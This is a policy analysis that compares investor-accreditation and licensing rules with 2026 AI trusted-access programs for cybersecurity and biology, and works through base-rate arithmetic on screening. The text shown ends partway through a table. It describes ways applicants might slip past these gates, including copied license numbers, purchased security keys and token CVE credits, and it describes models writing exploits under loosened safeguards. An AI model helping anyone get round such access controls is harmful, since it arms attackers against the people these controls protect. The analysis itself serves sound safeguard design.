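# Whether Wealth and Professional Credentials Work as Tests for Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities

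## How investment rules, professional licenses and AI programs decide who gets access

Developers of the most capable AI systems release some abilities, mostly in computer hacking and biology, only to users they have approved. Rules that give some people access to a product, material or capability and refuse others, called gates here, are much older than AI. In the United States, securities regulators mainly use income and wealth to decide who may buy certain risky investments, and state authorities use exams and background checks to decide who may practice law or accounting. Decades of experience with those rules can help AI developers judge whether an applicant's money or professional standing is good evidence that the applicant can be trusted with a dangerous tool.

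Alcohol sales show how most access rules work. Legislators want to keep alcohol from people too immature to handle it. A bartender cannot measure maturity, so legislators chose age, which is easy to check on a driver's license. Age is a proxy, a trait that is easy to check, used in place of one that is hard to check. Serving a reckless forty-year-old is a false admission, and turning away a sensible twenty-year-old is a false refusal. If a nineteen-year-old gets a drink with an older brother's license, the fault lies with the identity check rather than the choice of proxy. The bartender also cannot tell from a license whether a customer plans to give the alcohol to children.

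### Why most people cannot buy some investments

A company that wants to sell shares or bonds to the general public in the United States must first register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The Securities Act of 1933 requires the company to publish a detailed disclosure document and then report at regular intervals. Orcutt, in *Amending Regulation D's Accredited-Investor Definition to Allow Natural Persons to Opt Out*, explains that this requirement exists because companies know far more about their own prospects than buyers do. Unsophisticated buyers may therefore pay too much. Sophisticated buyers know they are at a disadvantage but often cannot tell honest companies from dishonest ones, so they offer every company a lower price, which hurts honest companies too.

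Registering securities for public sale is slow and expensive, and in 1933 Congress exempted sales where it saw "no practical need" for registration. A private offering is a sale of securities under such an exemption, without the registration and disclosure of a public sale. The Congressional Research Service's *The Incentivizing New Ventures and Economic Strength Through Capital Formation (INVEST) Act* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, describes private markets as less transparent than public ones, with assets that are harder to sell and value. Fees are also higher. Hedge funds usually charge 1 to 2 percent a year plus a fifth of any profit, while the average equity mutual fund charged 0.40 percent in 2024.

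People still want access to private investments because companies now wait longer before listing on a stock exchange, or never list, so much of their fastest growth happens while their shares are private. Rule 506, the exemption that companies use most, accounted for 50.9 percent of all the capital raised in US securities offerings in the two years to June 2024, by Orcutt's count. People who don't qualify can't invest in a large part of the market, though they also avoid its risks.

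### From "fend for themselves" to a number

The 1933 act exempted sales "not involving any public offering" but did not define a public offering. The Supreme Court considered the question in *SEC v. Ralston Purina Co.* (1953). Ralston Purina had offered its own unregistered stock to what it called "key employees." According to the *Michigan Law Review*'s case note *Corporations*, the offer went to about 500 of the company's 7,000 workers. The SEC sued to stop the sales. The trial court dismissed the suit and the appeals court agreed, according to the copy of the opinion at Justia.

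The Supreme Court reversed, with two justices dissenting. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Clark wrote that the exemption should depend on whether the buyers need the act's protection, and that an offering to people "shown to be able to fend for themselves" is not a public one. Ralston Purina had relied on the label "key employee" as a proxy, without showing that the employees it described knew enough to do without a registration statement.

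That test measures the right thing but is hard to apply. A company raising money had to guess whether a court would later consider its buyers capable, and if it guessed wrong, it had sold securities illegally. In 1982 the SEC gave sellers a way to avoid this guess with Regulation D, a set of exemptions that includes Rule 506. Regulation D relies on a defined class of people and institutions, called accredited investors, who may buy unregistered securities. Individuals usually qualify through income or net worth. Wealth serves as a proxy for both financial sophistication and the ability to survive a loss, though Orcutt calls it an imperfect approximation at best. Sellers gained certainty because they could compare a buyer's finances with a fixed figure before the sale.

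Part of the older approach survives in Rule 506(b), under which a company may not advertise but may sell to any number of accredited investors plus up to 35 others who meet a sophistication requirement. For those 35, someone has to judge the individual buyer, as in *Ralston Purina*. The SEC estimates that only 6 percent of Rule 506(b) offerings begun between 2009 and 2022 included any non-accredited buyer. Orcutt attributes this rarity to the cost of the extensive disclosure that a company must provide if it sells to even one such buyer, so the figure doesn't by itself show that judging people is too hard. Under Rule 506(c), a company may advertise freely, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must take reasonable steps to verify it, whereas under 506(b) sellers often take the buyer's word.

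### Who qualifies as of December 2026

A person can qualify as an accredited investor by earning more than $200,000 a year, or $300,000 together with a spouse or partner, or by having a net worth above $1 million, excluding their main home. The SEC set these thresholds in the 1980s and has never adjusted them for inflation, so a far larger share of households now meets them.

In 2020 the SEC added two routes to accredited investor status that do not depend on wealth. One is for "knowledgeable employees" of a private fund, who may invest in that fund. The other is for holders of certain securities licenses, which *SEC floats CFP route to accredited investor status, fund rules refresh* (Almazora, 2026) lists as the Series 7 (general stockbroking), Series 65 (investment advice) and Series 82 (the sale of private offerings). The amendment separated knowledge from the ability to absorb losses,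 which the wealth test had combined. A junior broker with student debt and no savings now qualifies on knowledge alone, although a bad investment could hurt that broker far more than it would hurt a millionaire.

Congress and the SEC have both since worked on further ways to qualify as an accredited investor. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the INVEST Act, a package of capital-markets bills, by 302 votes to 123. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act would accredit people with certain professional knowledge, direct the SEC to set up a qualifying exam, and adjust the net worth threshold for inflation. It went to committee in the Senate. In June 2026 the Angel Capital Association's *Support letter for INVEST amendment to NDAA* (2026) urged a House committee to allow a floor debate on attaching the act to the annual defense bill. The act was still pending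 in July, according to AltsWire's *House bill ties accredited investor status to adviser advice not net worth*, which reported on a newer bill from Representative Downing. That bill would accredit people who take professional advice on the investment, so a buyer could in effect qualify through an adviser's competence.

The SEC made its own move on September 30, 2026. The SEC (2026) asked for public comment on five more credentials:

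- a license as a certified public accountant (CPA)
- a charter as a Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA)
- certification as a Certified Financial Planner (CFP)
- the Series 79 license for investment bankers
- the Series 86 and 87 licenses for research analysts

It also asked about an exam that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, would develop. According to Hunter (2026), *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets*, the exam would have roughly 75 multiple-choice questions, last two hours and cost about $100. Anyone 18 or older could take it, and a pass would be good for ten years. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said at the meeting that he agreed wealth should not be the only way to qualify, because it is not the only sign that someone can judge an investment.

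None of this is law yet. The comment period runs for 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so it could not have closed before the end of November. On November 11, *SEC Proposal Would Include CPAs as Accredited Investors* (O'Bannon, 2026) still described the accountants' route as a proposal. As of early December 2026, individuals qualify only through the wealth thresholds or the criteria added in 2020.

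### What a license adds to a certificate

The SEC's list includes several kinds of credential, and the differences between them matter when deciding who gets access. A credential here is any certificate, license, membership or affiliation that an applicant offers as evidence of skill or standing.

At its simplest, a certificate is evidence that its holder knew certain things on a particular day. The FINRA exam would be close to this. Someone who passed at 25 would keep the status until 35, even if they had forgotten all of it, and this kind of exam doesn't measure how a person behaves.

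A professional license is legal permission to practice an occupation. To become a lawyer, for example, a candidate usually has to pass the bar exam and a separate review of character and fitness, which covers matters such as criminal convictions, unpaid debts and past dishonesty. After admission, a disciplinary body hears complaints, and the state's courts can suspend or disbar lawyers. The exam tests skill only once, but the disciplinary body keeps a record of conduct for as long as the lawyer practices, and a lawyer who is disbarred can lose their livelihood.

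The private bodies behind the CFA and CFP designations enforce codes of conduct and can withdraw the title. Losing the title is a lighter penalty than losing a professional license, though, and so presumably a weaker deterrent. A disbarred lawyer may not practice law, while a financial planner who loses the CFP mark may still be free to give financial advice.

An access program can rely on a profession's disciplinary system instead of running its own. The SEC is considering credentials that people hold "in good standing," so an accountant who lost the license would also lose accredited investor status. The protection this gives depends on how often licensing boards find misconduct and act on it, and on whether the misconduct they look for resembles the misuse the program is meant to prevent.

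### Why AI developers began to check the user

A trusted access program is an AI developer's arrangement for giving approved users capabilities, or looser safeguards, that the public does not get. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) explains the reasoning for such a program in cybersecurity. An engineer who wants to fix the vulnerabilities in a piece of code and an intruder who wants to exploit them may send the same request. A developer that judges only the wording has to help both, which arms attackers, or refuse both, and OpenAI concedes that such restrictions have long hindered good-faith work. The company also expected models with similar abilities to become widely available soon, including models that anyone can download, and wanted defenders to have the tools first. It therefore based part of the decision on who was making the request, through what it called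 an "identity and trust-based framework." The same problem arises in biology, where knowing what makes a virus spread more easily can help a vaccine researcher or someone planning an outbreak. Knowledge and tools with both legitimate and harmful uses are called dual-use.

### Four things a gate may try to establish

People who call an applicant "qualified" may mean that the applicant can afford a loss, is competent, is who they claim to be, or means no harm. Evidence of one of these traits can be useless for judging another.

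The ability to bear a loss is the simplest of these traits and the one wealth measures most directly. A household with $5 million can absorb a $50,000 loss on a failed startup. This ability is relevant when the applicant is the one who would bear the loss.

Competence is the ability to judge what one is getting and to use it properly. Ralston Purina failed to show that its employees had it, and exams try to measure it. More competence is always welcome in people seeking access to investments, but in people seeking access to hacking tools it is also a risk, because a skilled attacker can do more damage than a clumsy one with the same tool.

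An identity check tests whether the applicant is the person or organization they claim to be. Every other check depends on it, because an applicant could copy someone else's license number from a public register. Banks have the most developed identity checks, under a duty called "know your customer" (KYC). A bank must identify each customer and assess the risk they pose, both before it opens the account and while the account is in use.

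Intent is what the applicant plans to do with the access. Gatekeepers cannot observe it directly, so they rely on evidence about the applicant's past, such as a criminal record, a disciplinary history or an employer willing to vouch for them. Intent can also change after access is granted, so an insider, someone who misuses properly granted access, may have passed every check honestly.

The accredited-investor rule covers the first two traits but barely addresses intent, for good reason. In a private offering the seller is the party most likely to cheat, and the rule screens the buyers, who are the potential victims. Orcutt can therefore propose letting people who fail the wealth test waive their protection and invest anyway, starting with Rule 506(b) offerings, where companies cannot advertise and buyers generally know the seller already. The person signing that waiver is the one who would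 lose the money. With hacking tools, the losses would fall on the owners of the computers that the applicant breaks into, and the applicant cannot waive protection on their behalf.

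## What AI access programs require of applicants in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a program that loosens safeguards on cybersecurity work for approved users, and OpenAI runs several more for biology. In cybersecurity, individuals can reach the lowest tier by proving their identity and securing their account, but the most permissive tools go almost entirely to organizations. Neither company asks individual applicants about their income or savings. The US government has also influenced who gets some models, though it describes the companies' cooperation as voluntary.

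### OpenAI's cybersecurity program

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, 2026. The company had trained its newest model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to refuse plainly malicious requests such as stealing passwords, and it used automated monitors to look for suspicious activity. Individuals could get these safeguards loosened by passing an automated identity check, and researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only program. Approved users were still not allowed to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

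OpenAI expanded the program in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as it announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It added tiers for people willing to give more proof that they defend computer systems for a living. The highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests, which could, for example, check a compiled program for malware without its source code. OpenAI first offered the model to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. It warned that it might limit access for customers whose use it could not see, such as those with zero data retention, meaning OpenAI doesn't store their prompts and answers.

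In the April announcement, OpenAI also said it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding" who gets access for legitimate use. It promised "clear, objective criteria," such as identity verification and know-your-customer checks, which it planned to automate over time. Both examples establish who an applicant is. Since a passport is either genuine or forged, identity is the easiest criterion to make objective.

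The current criteria are broader and much less objective. OpenAI now considers identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem," but gives no threshold or weight for any of them. Unlike an investor checking the income threshold, a security researcher can't tell from OpenAI's list whether they qualify. The last criterion also favors applicants whose work protects many other people, and these will often be large companies.

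The first participants that OpenAI named fit that pattern. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 companies, eight of them banks or investment firms, including JPMorgan Chase and BlackRock. Most of the others are large technology or security companies such as Cisco and NVIDIA. The list is only weak evidence that OpenAI selects for size, because big banks have a lot to defend and a company is likely to announce its best-known customers first. The list also includes smaller security specialists such as SpecterOps, and OpenAI gave free usage credits to others, including Trail of Bits.

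### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August OpenAI divided the program into two tiers under the name Daybreak, as described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue reduces general-purpose models' refusals of defensive work, such as analyzing malware or checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity. Its users can develop exploits (working attacks on a software flaw) and carry out penetration tests (attacks on a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses).

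The Blue and Red tiers carry very different risks. OpenAI tested how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as getting around a login system or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0 percent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model it is built on, completed 1.5 percent with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. The model would therefore still refuse nearly all such requests from an attacker who got into Blue.

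Lower-tier access is still useful to an attacker. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example from the program's earlier, three-level version. By default, the model refused to write an exploit for a flaw that was already public. With basic trusted access, it wrote the exploit but declined to run it against a live website. A criminal could run that code against anyone who had not installed the fix.

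Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to approved organizations and some individuals OpenAI has admitted as exceptions. An organization's administrator must approve and submit its application. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval in addition to Red, and requests to it through OpenAI's API must come from approved IP addresses. OpenAI also requires Red for reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest flagship, so Blue users get looser safeguards only on older or less capable models. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee admission to either tier.

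### Identity checks and security keys

According to OpenAI, an individual applying for Blue first needs an eligible paid plan. They then turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. They must register at least two secure ways to sign in, including one physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. They can start the identity check only after completing these steps.

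Persona, an identity-verification company, runs OpenAI's identity check. Willison (2026), in his blog post *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, described the April version as a photo of a government-issued ID. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* also lists know-your-customer checks and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Applicants must be at least 18, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Completing all the steps doesn't guarantee approval, and OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a rejection or explain which checks led to it.

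OpenAI made the physical key compulsory in stages. In May it announced that individuals using its most permissive cyber models would need Advanced Account Security from June 1. Organizations could instead attest that their sign-in systems resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away their login details. In August OpenAI extended the rule to every individual in Daybreak and made a physical key mandatory from September 1, though its later instructions gave existing users until October 1. Users who don't comply lose trusted access but can keep using ChatGPT. OpenAI also tightened restrictions on high-risk organizations and countries as part of the same effort, according to *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* by the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard for these keys.

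A physical security key protects an approved account from thieves. The secret that unlocks the account stays inside the key, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone. But an attacker can buy a key as easily as a defender can, so owning one is not evidence of good intentions.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic offered a single level of access until October. Its revised program, described in *Cyber Verification Program* (updated October 6, 2026), has three tiers. All three include recent versions of Claude Mythos, the company's strongest model line for cybersecurity, along with its Opus and Sonnet models. The tiers differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards.

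| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organizations | No default limit for organizations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

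Defense Access is comparable to OpenAI's Blue tier. An individual submits a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and business registration number. Both describe their security work and accept the terms, and neither needs a certificate or a reference. Organizations also attest that their staff use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and they must replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use the model, and anyone who steals one can use the model until the key expires.

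From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will require organizations to use phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and will no longer accept API keys. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which software proves its identity through the customer's existing cloud or sign-in service and receives a temporary credential. These rules do not change the identity check for applicants.

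### The evidence for Red Team Access

Red Team Access is for organizations whose staff attack systems as their core work. A red team acts as an attacker to test an organization's defenses. Anthropic asks each of four kinds of applicant for different evidence.

A company with its own red team has to prove that it runs a serious security program. It can submit any one of the following:

- the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report
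- a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which shows that it meets an international standard for managing information security
- a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor describes how well its security controls worked over a period
- a paid bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, that has run for at least a year

Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, can instead cite a security obligation for their sector. The company must also name the team and its leader, estimate the team's size, and confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. It must show the testers' skill with an offensive-security certification such as OSCP or GPEN, public research, or a redacted test report. Government red teams submit the same material except proof of a security program.

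An established security firm needs only one item in its own name. This can be accreditation from a body such as CREST, which certifies penetration-testing companies, or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. Anthropic also accepts a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalog of known software flaws, or the authority to issue entries in that list. A smaller firm without any of these must provide a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and proof of client work in the past 12 months.

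These items are evidence of different things. An ISO certificate concerns how a company protects its information, and a company with mediocre testers could hold one. An offensive-security certification shows that a person knows how to attack a system, a skill criminals also need. A CVE credit is better evidence of conduct, because it usually means the finder reported a flaw instead of exploiting or selling it. But it reflects only one decision about one flaw, and a dishonest firm could report a minor flaw to earn the credit while keeping more serious ones secret.

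Anthropic prefers evidence it can check itself, such as a public registry or the issuer's website. A LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant's. These requirements make it harder to invent a credential or use someone else's.

For the two upper tiers, organizations also attest that they run background checks on their people. Anthropic does not specify what those checks must cover, so the employer decides how thorough they are. Organizations must also restrict use to company-controlled devices and company accounts, and control which outside systems their network can reach. They may add new users later, up to the limit, but only from the team they named in the application.

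Specialized Access has the strictest review. An organization must show that it is authorized to test critical systems, and it must identify tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow. Operating a power grid is not enough to qualify. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Some rules apply to approved users in every tier. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It retains users' data to look for misuse, unless an organization already has an exemption. Security companies need separate approval to use the program for customers, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers send their own requests to the model. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

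### Access by invitation through Project Glasswing

Before Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants, it chose the users itself. On April 7, Nolan (2026) reported the launch of Project Glasswing in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. The project gave selected companies the unreleased model to prepare their defenses. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the goal was to let organizations that secure critical software find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

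Favoring large companies here is easier to justify by their reach than by treating size as a sign of honesty. A fix from Microsoft or Apple can protect hundreds of millions of people, so giving such companies a head start does a lot of good even if smaller firms are just as trustworthy. But choosing by size alone can miss important software, including many programs that volunteers maintain and large companies depend on. Anthropic included open-source security foundations in Glasswing and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

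By August, Anthropic was expanding Glasswing with the US government, focusing on organizations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. It also began offering Mythos 5 in a form that depends less on vetting. Customers of its Claude Security product can have the model scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't give it other instructions. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest kind because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward an attack. A dishonest Claude Security customer could still learn about flaws in code they submit, but couldn't ask the model to write an exploit.

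*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a related arrangement at OpenAI, which lets approved partners build its cyber models into security products and services for their own customers. Each partner has to control what its customers can do. The consulting firm Accenture is one of the companies involved.

### Access for biology

OpenAI's biology programs admit institutions and research teams rather than individuals acting alone. One likely reason is that a university or drug company already has safety rules and staff to enforce them, while a person working at home has neither.

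Organizations can use OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to apply for looser safeguards on its general-purpose models. The person applying must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to act for the organization, and the research must fit the institution's mission. To address insider risk, the terms include channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks "where appropriate," and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organization must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

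The same terms contain an indemnity, the applicant's promise to cover OpenAI's costs if someone harmed by use that breaks the rules brings a claim. This is the closest that any of these programs comes to a reason for checking wealth, since a promise to pay is worth little from an organization with no money. Unlike in a private offering, the applicant's money would help pay for harm to others. But no payment would undo an outbreak, and the terms set no minimum for assets or insurance.

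An older route, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, serves selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company and apply through their account representative. After considering their biosafety and security controls and the intended use, OpenAI permits more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks content related to weapons. OpenAI can easily check whether it has an existing business relationship with an institution, but that relationship mainly shows that the institution is a customer.

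GPT-Rosalind is a separate family of models trained for the life sciences. OpenAI first offered it in April to qualified business customers in the United States, then opened it to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment.

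OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, with closer monitoring. Research covers more advanced biology and requires an additional review. University laboratories in the United States have their own application route, led by the scientist in charge. One laboratory's approval does not extend to everyone with an email address at that university, so affiliation with a well-known institution is not enough to get access, and neither is buying a subscription.

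OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind to teams working on defenses against disease, including academics, nonprofits and small companies. Applicants submit a project plan and answer questions about responsible use, security and whether their team is ready to do the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, among the organizations using the model. OpenAI also grants access to selected US and allied government bodies.

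Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards active for users approved under any tier of its Cyber Verification Program, including a red team that has passed the government's review.

### How the US government became involved

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, for security testing. Participation is voluntary, and according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch.

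The government nevertheless influenced two major releases that month, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) recounts. It barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newly launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply. On June 26 it allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. That day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers approved by the administration. OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process permanent. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written an AI bill, complained that officials were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight."

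How much control the government kept after June is less clear. In July CNBC reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models (reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One of these people said that Gold Eagle, a new government program that works with private companies to find and fix software flaws, would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and told CNBC that their timing and scope were entirely up to the companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described the same shift of power toward the government. The June releases show that a government request can, at least for a while, have much the same effect as an order,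 whatever its legal status.

The approved companies became known as "trusted partners," and they get access to advanced models before the public does. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America. Companies that want to join face much more uncertainty about how to qualify than investors do under the accredited-investor rule.

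The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of those who had read it were large companies and that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published. The framework covers model testing, so publishing it would not necessarily reveal how officials choose trusted partners.

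Some of the June restrictions have ended. The administration restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after negotiations with Anthropic, and OpenAI now lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the general-purpose models available without Daybreak approval. The government still helps review applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the trusted partner list still determines who gets new models first.

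### What each requirement tests

None of the OpenAI or Anthropic programs sets a personal wealth threshold. Money matters indirectly, through paid plans, business agreements and forms of proof that are easier for large organizations to obtain. An ISO certificate, for example, is evidence of good security, but a company needs staff and money to get one.

The table sorts the main requirements by what they test. Account security is separate from the applicant's identity and intent because a thief can misuse an honest person's access. The security requirements are the most precise, probably because a developer can verify a physical key or an expiry date automatically. For intent, developers rely mostly on the applicant's own description of the work, signed promises, and an employer's statement that it has carried out checks.

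| What it tests | OpenAI, cybersecurity | Anthropic, cybersecurity | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth or size | Paid plan for individuals; Red mostly limited to organizations | Paid plan or billing account; upper tiers limited to organizations; indirectly, ISO 27001 certificate, SOC 2 report or paid bug bounty | Existing business agreement on some routes; indirectly, promise to cover costs |
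| Competence | Cybersecurity capabilities; ability to help other defenders | Offensive-security certifications, CVE credits, accreditations, published research, test reports | Project plan and team readiness for the biodefense program |
| Identity | Government ID, know-your-customer checks, minimum age of 18 for individuals | Photo ID and possible selfie; business registration for organizations | Verified identity, affiliation and authority to apply |
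| Intent | Intended use; promise to do only authorized work | Description of work; advance permission for tests; employer's background checks in upper tiers | Research purpose that fits the institution; safeguards against insiders |
| Security of the account | Physical key for individuals; phishing-resistant sign-in | Multi-factor authentication and limits on API keys; controlled devices and networks in upper tiers | Approved users only; secure, managed workspaces for GPT-Rosalind |

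## Deciding what the gate must detect, and calculating what a proxy can do

The accredited-investor rule protects the applicant, while an AI access program protects everyone else from the people it admits. An investor who exaggerates their income gives up their own protection, so most people have some reason to tell the truth. An attacker applying for AI access gains from lying and will study the criteria to lie well. Admitting the wrong person to an AI program can also do more harm, because a single intrusion can shut down thousands of computers, while an investor usually can't lose more than they put in.

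The two gates also screen for traits that are probably not equally common. Many people would struggle to judge a private offering, so even a rough test sorts a lot of them correctly. Malicious applicants to an AI program are presumably a small minority, and the developer has to find them among thousands of honest ones. Wealth or a certificate can help only if honest applicants are more likely than malicious ones to have it.

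### Whether skilled users are more dangerous

A test for investors is meant to detect competence, but for AI access there are arguments both that skill makes an applicant riskier and that it makes the applicant safer.

One argument is that skilled people pose a greater risk because the model adds to what they can already do. A skilled attacker knows what to ask for, notices the model's mistakes and can carry out the resulting plan. If so, a program that requires proof of hacking ability, as Anthropic does for Red Team Access, would select the people who could do the most damage if they were malicious. The opposing argument is that the model replaces skill, so a beginner gains a great deal from access, while an expert gains little because they already know most of what the model could explain.

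Suppose a beginner's attacks succeed 1 percent of the time without the model and 10 percent with it, while an expert's succeed 40 percent of the time without it and 45 percent with it. The expert is more dangerous with or without the model, but access adds nine percentage points for the beginner and only five for the expert. If the model instead raised the expert's rate to 70 percent, it would add 30 points. A developer can withhold the model but not the expert's skill, so it should compare how much the model adds for each.

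Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, has evidence for both arguments. In chemistry, the model's performance on scientific tasks matched the user's expertise, so experts got more out of it, but non-experts still did significantly better with the model than with the internet alone. In a biology exercise, Anthropic paired six biologists with specialists in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. This suggests the model made up for the specialist knowledge the generalists lacked, but six pairs is a very small sample, and the generalists all had PhDs.

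Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. On computer-based tasks, those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The group with language models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. They also had no AI, so the study doesn't show how much an expert would gain from the same models.

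Success at a computer may not carry over to a laboratory. In a trial with 153 novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found that AI access did not help people complete the main sequence of laboratory tasks, though few in either group finished it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the transcripts and notebooks for one task and found that many participants had used the wrong materials or method, often because the models had given bad advice. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI access as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded, but only 29 had used the right materials and method. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41 percent, which suggests that hands-on skill was less of an obstacle than some readers had concluded. The 2026 models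 no longer make several of the mistakes in that advice. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

For hacking, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found no clear, strong correlation between an attacker's skill and the risk that AI adds. This result comes from estimates rather than observed attacks. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one ransomware scenario, and a language model playing the part of experts produced more.

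On this evidence, skill doesn't reliably predict how much harm access would add. If the argument that experts gain little is right, honest experts gain little too, and a program reserved for them gives the model to the people who need it least. A developer can still ask for skill as evidence that an applicant will do useful defensive work, but skill isn't evidence that the applicant is honest.

### What happens to 10,000 applicants

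Suppose 10,000 people apply to a program and 20 of them are malicious. The program's checks admit 90 percent of honest applicants and 10 percent of malicious ones. It admits 8,982 honest people and 2 malicious ones, so the malicious share falls from 1 in 500 applicants to about 1 in 4,500 users. But it also refuses 998 honest people along with 18 malicious ones, so more than 98 percent of its refusals are mistakes.

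Now suppose the developer replaces those checks with a credential that 30 percent of honest applicants and 30 percent of malicious applicants hold. The program admits 2,994 honest people and 6 malicious ones, and it turns away 6,986 honest people. The malicious share of those admitted is 1 in 500, the same as among all applicants. Fewer attackers get in only because fewer people get in, so a lottery with the same number of places would do equally well.

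Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same results. It is simplest in terms of odds, here the number of malicious people compared with the number of honest ones:

> odds among admitted users = odds among applicants × (admission rate for malicious applicants ÷ admission rate for honest applicants)

The odds that an applicant is malicious are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. The original checks admit 10 percent of malicious applicants and 90 percent of honest ones, so the odds among those admitted fall to one ninth of that, or 1 to 4,491. The credential admits 30 percent of each group, so the odds stay at 1 to 499. A stricter rule lowers the malicious share only if it cuts the admission rate for malicious applicants by a larger proportion than the rate for honest ones. Admitting 1 percent of each group would still leave the share at 1 in 500.

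A gate's value also depends on the base rate, the share of applicants who are malicious. The table applies the original 90 and 10 percent admission rates to 10,000 applicants.

| Malicious applicants | Malicious people admitted | Honest people refused | Honest people refused for each malicious person stopped | Malicious share of admitted users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
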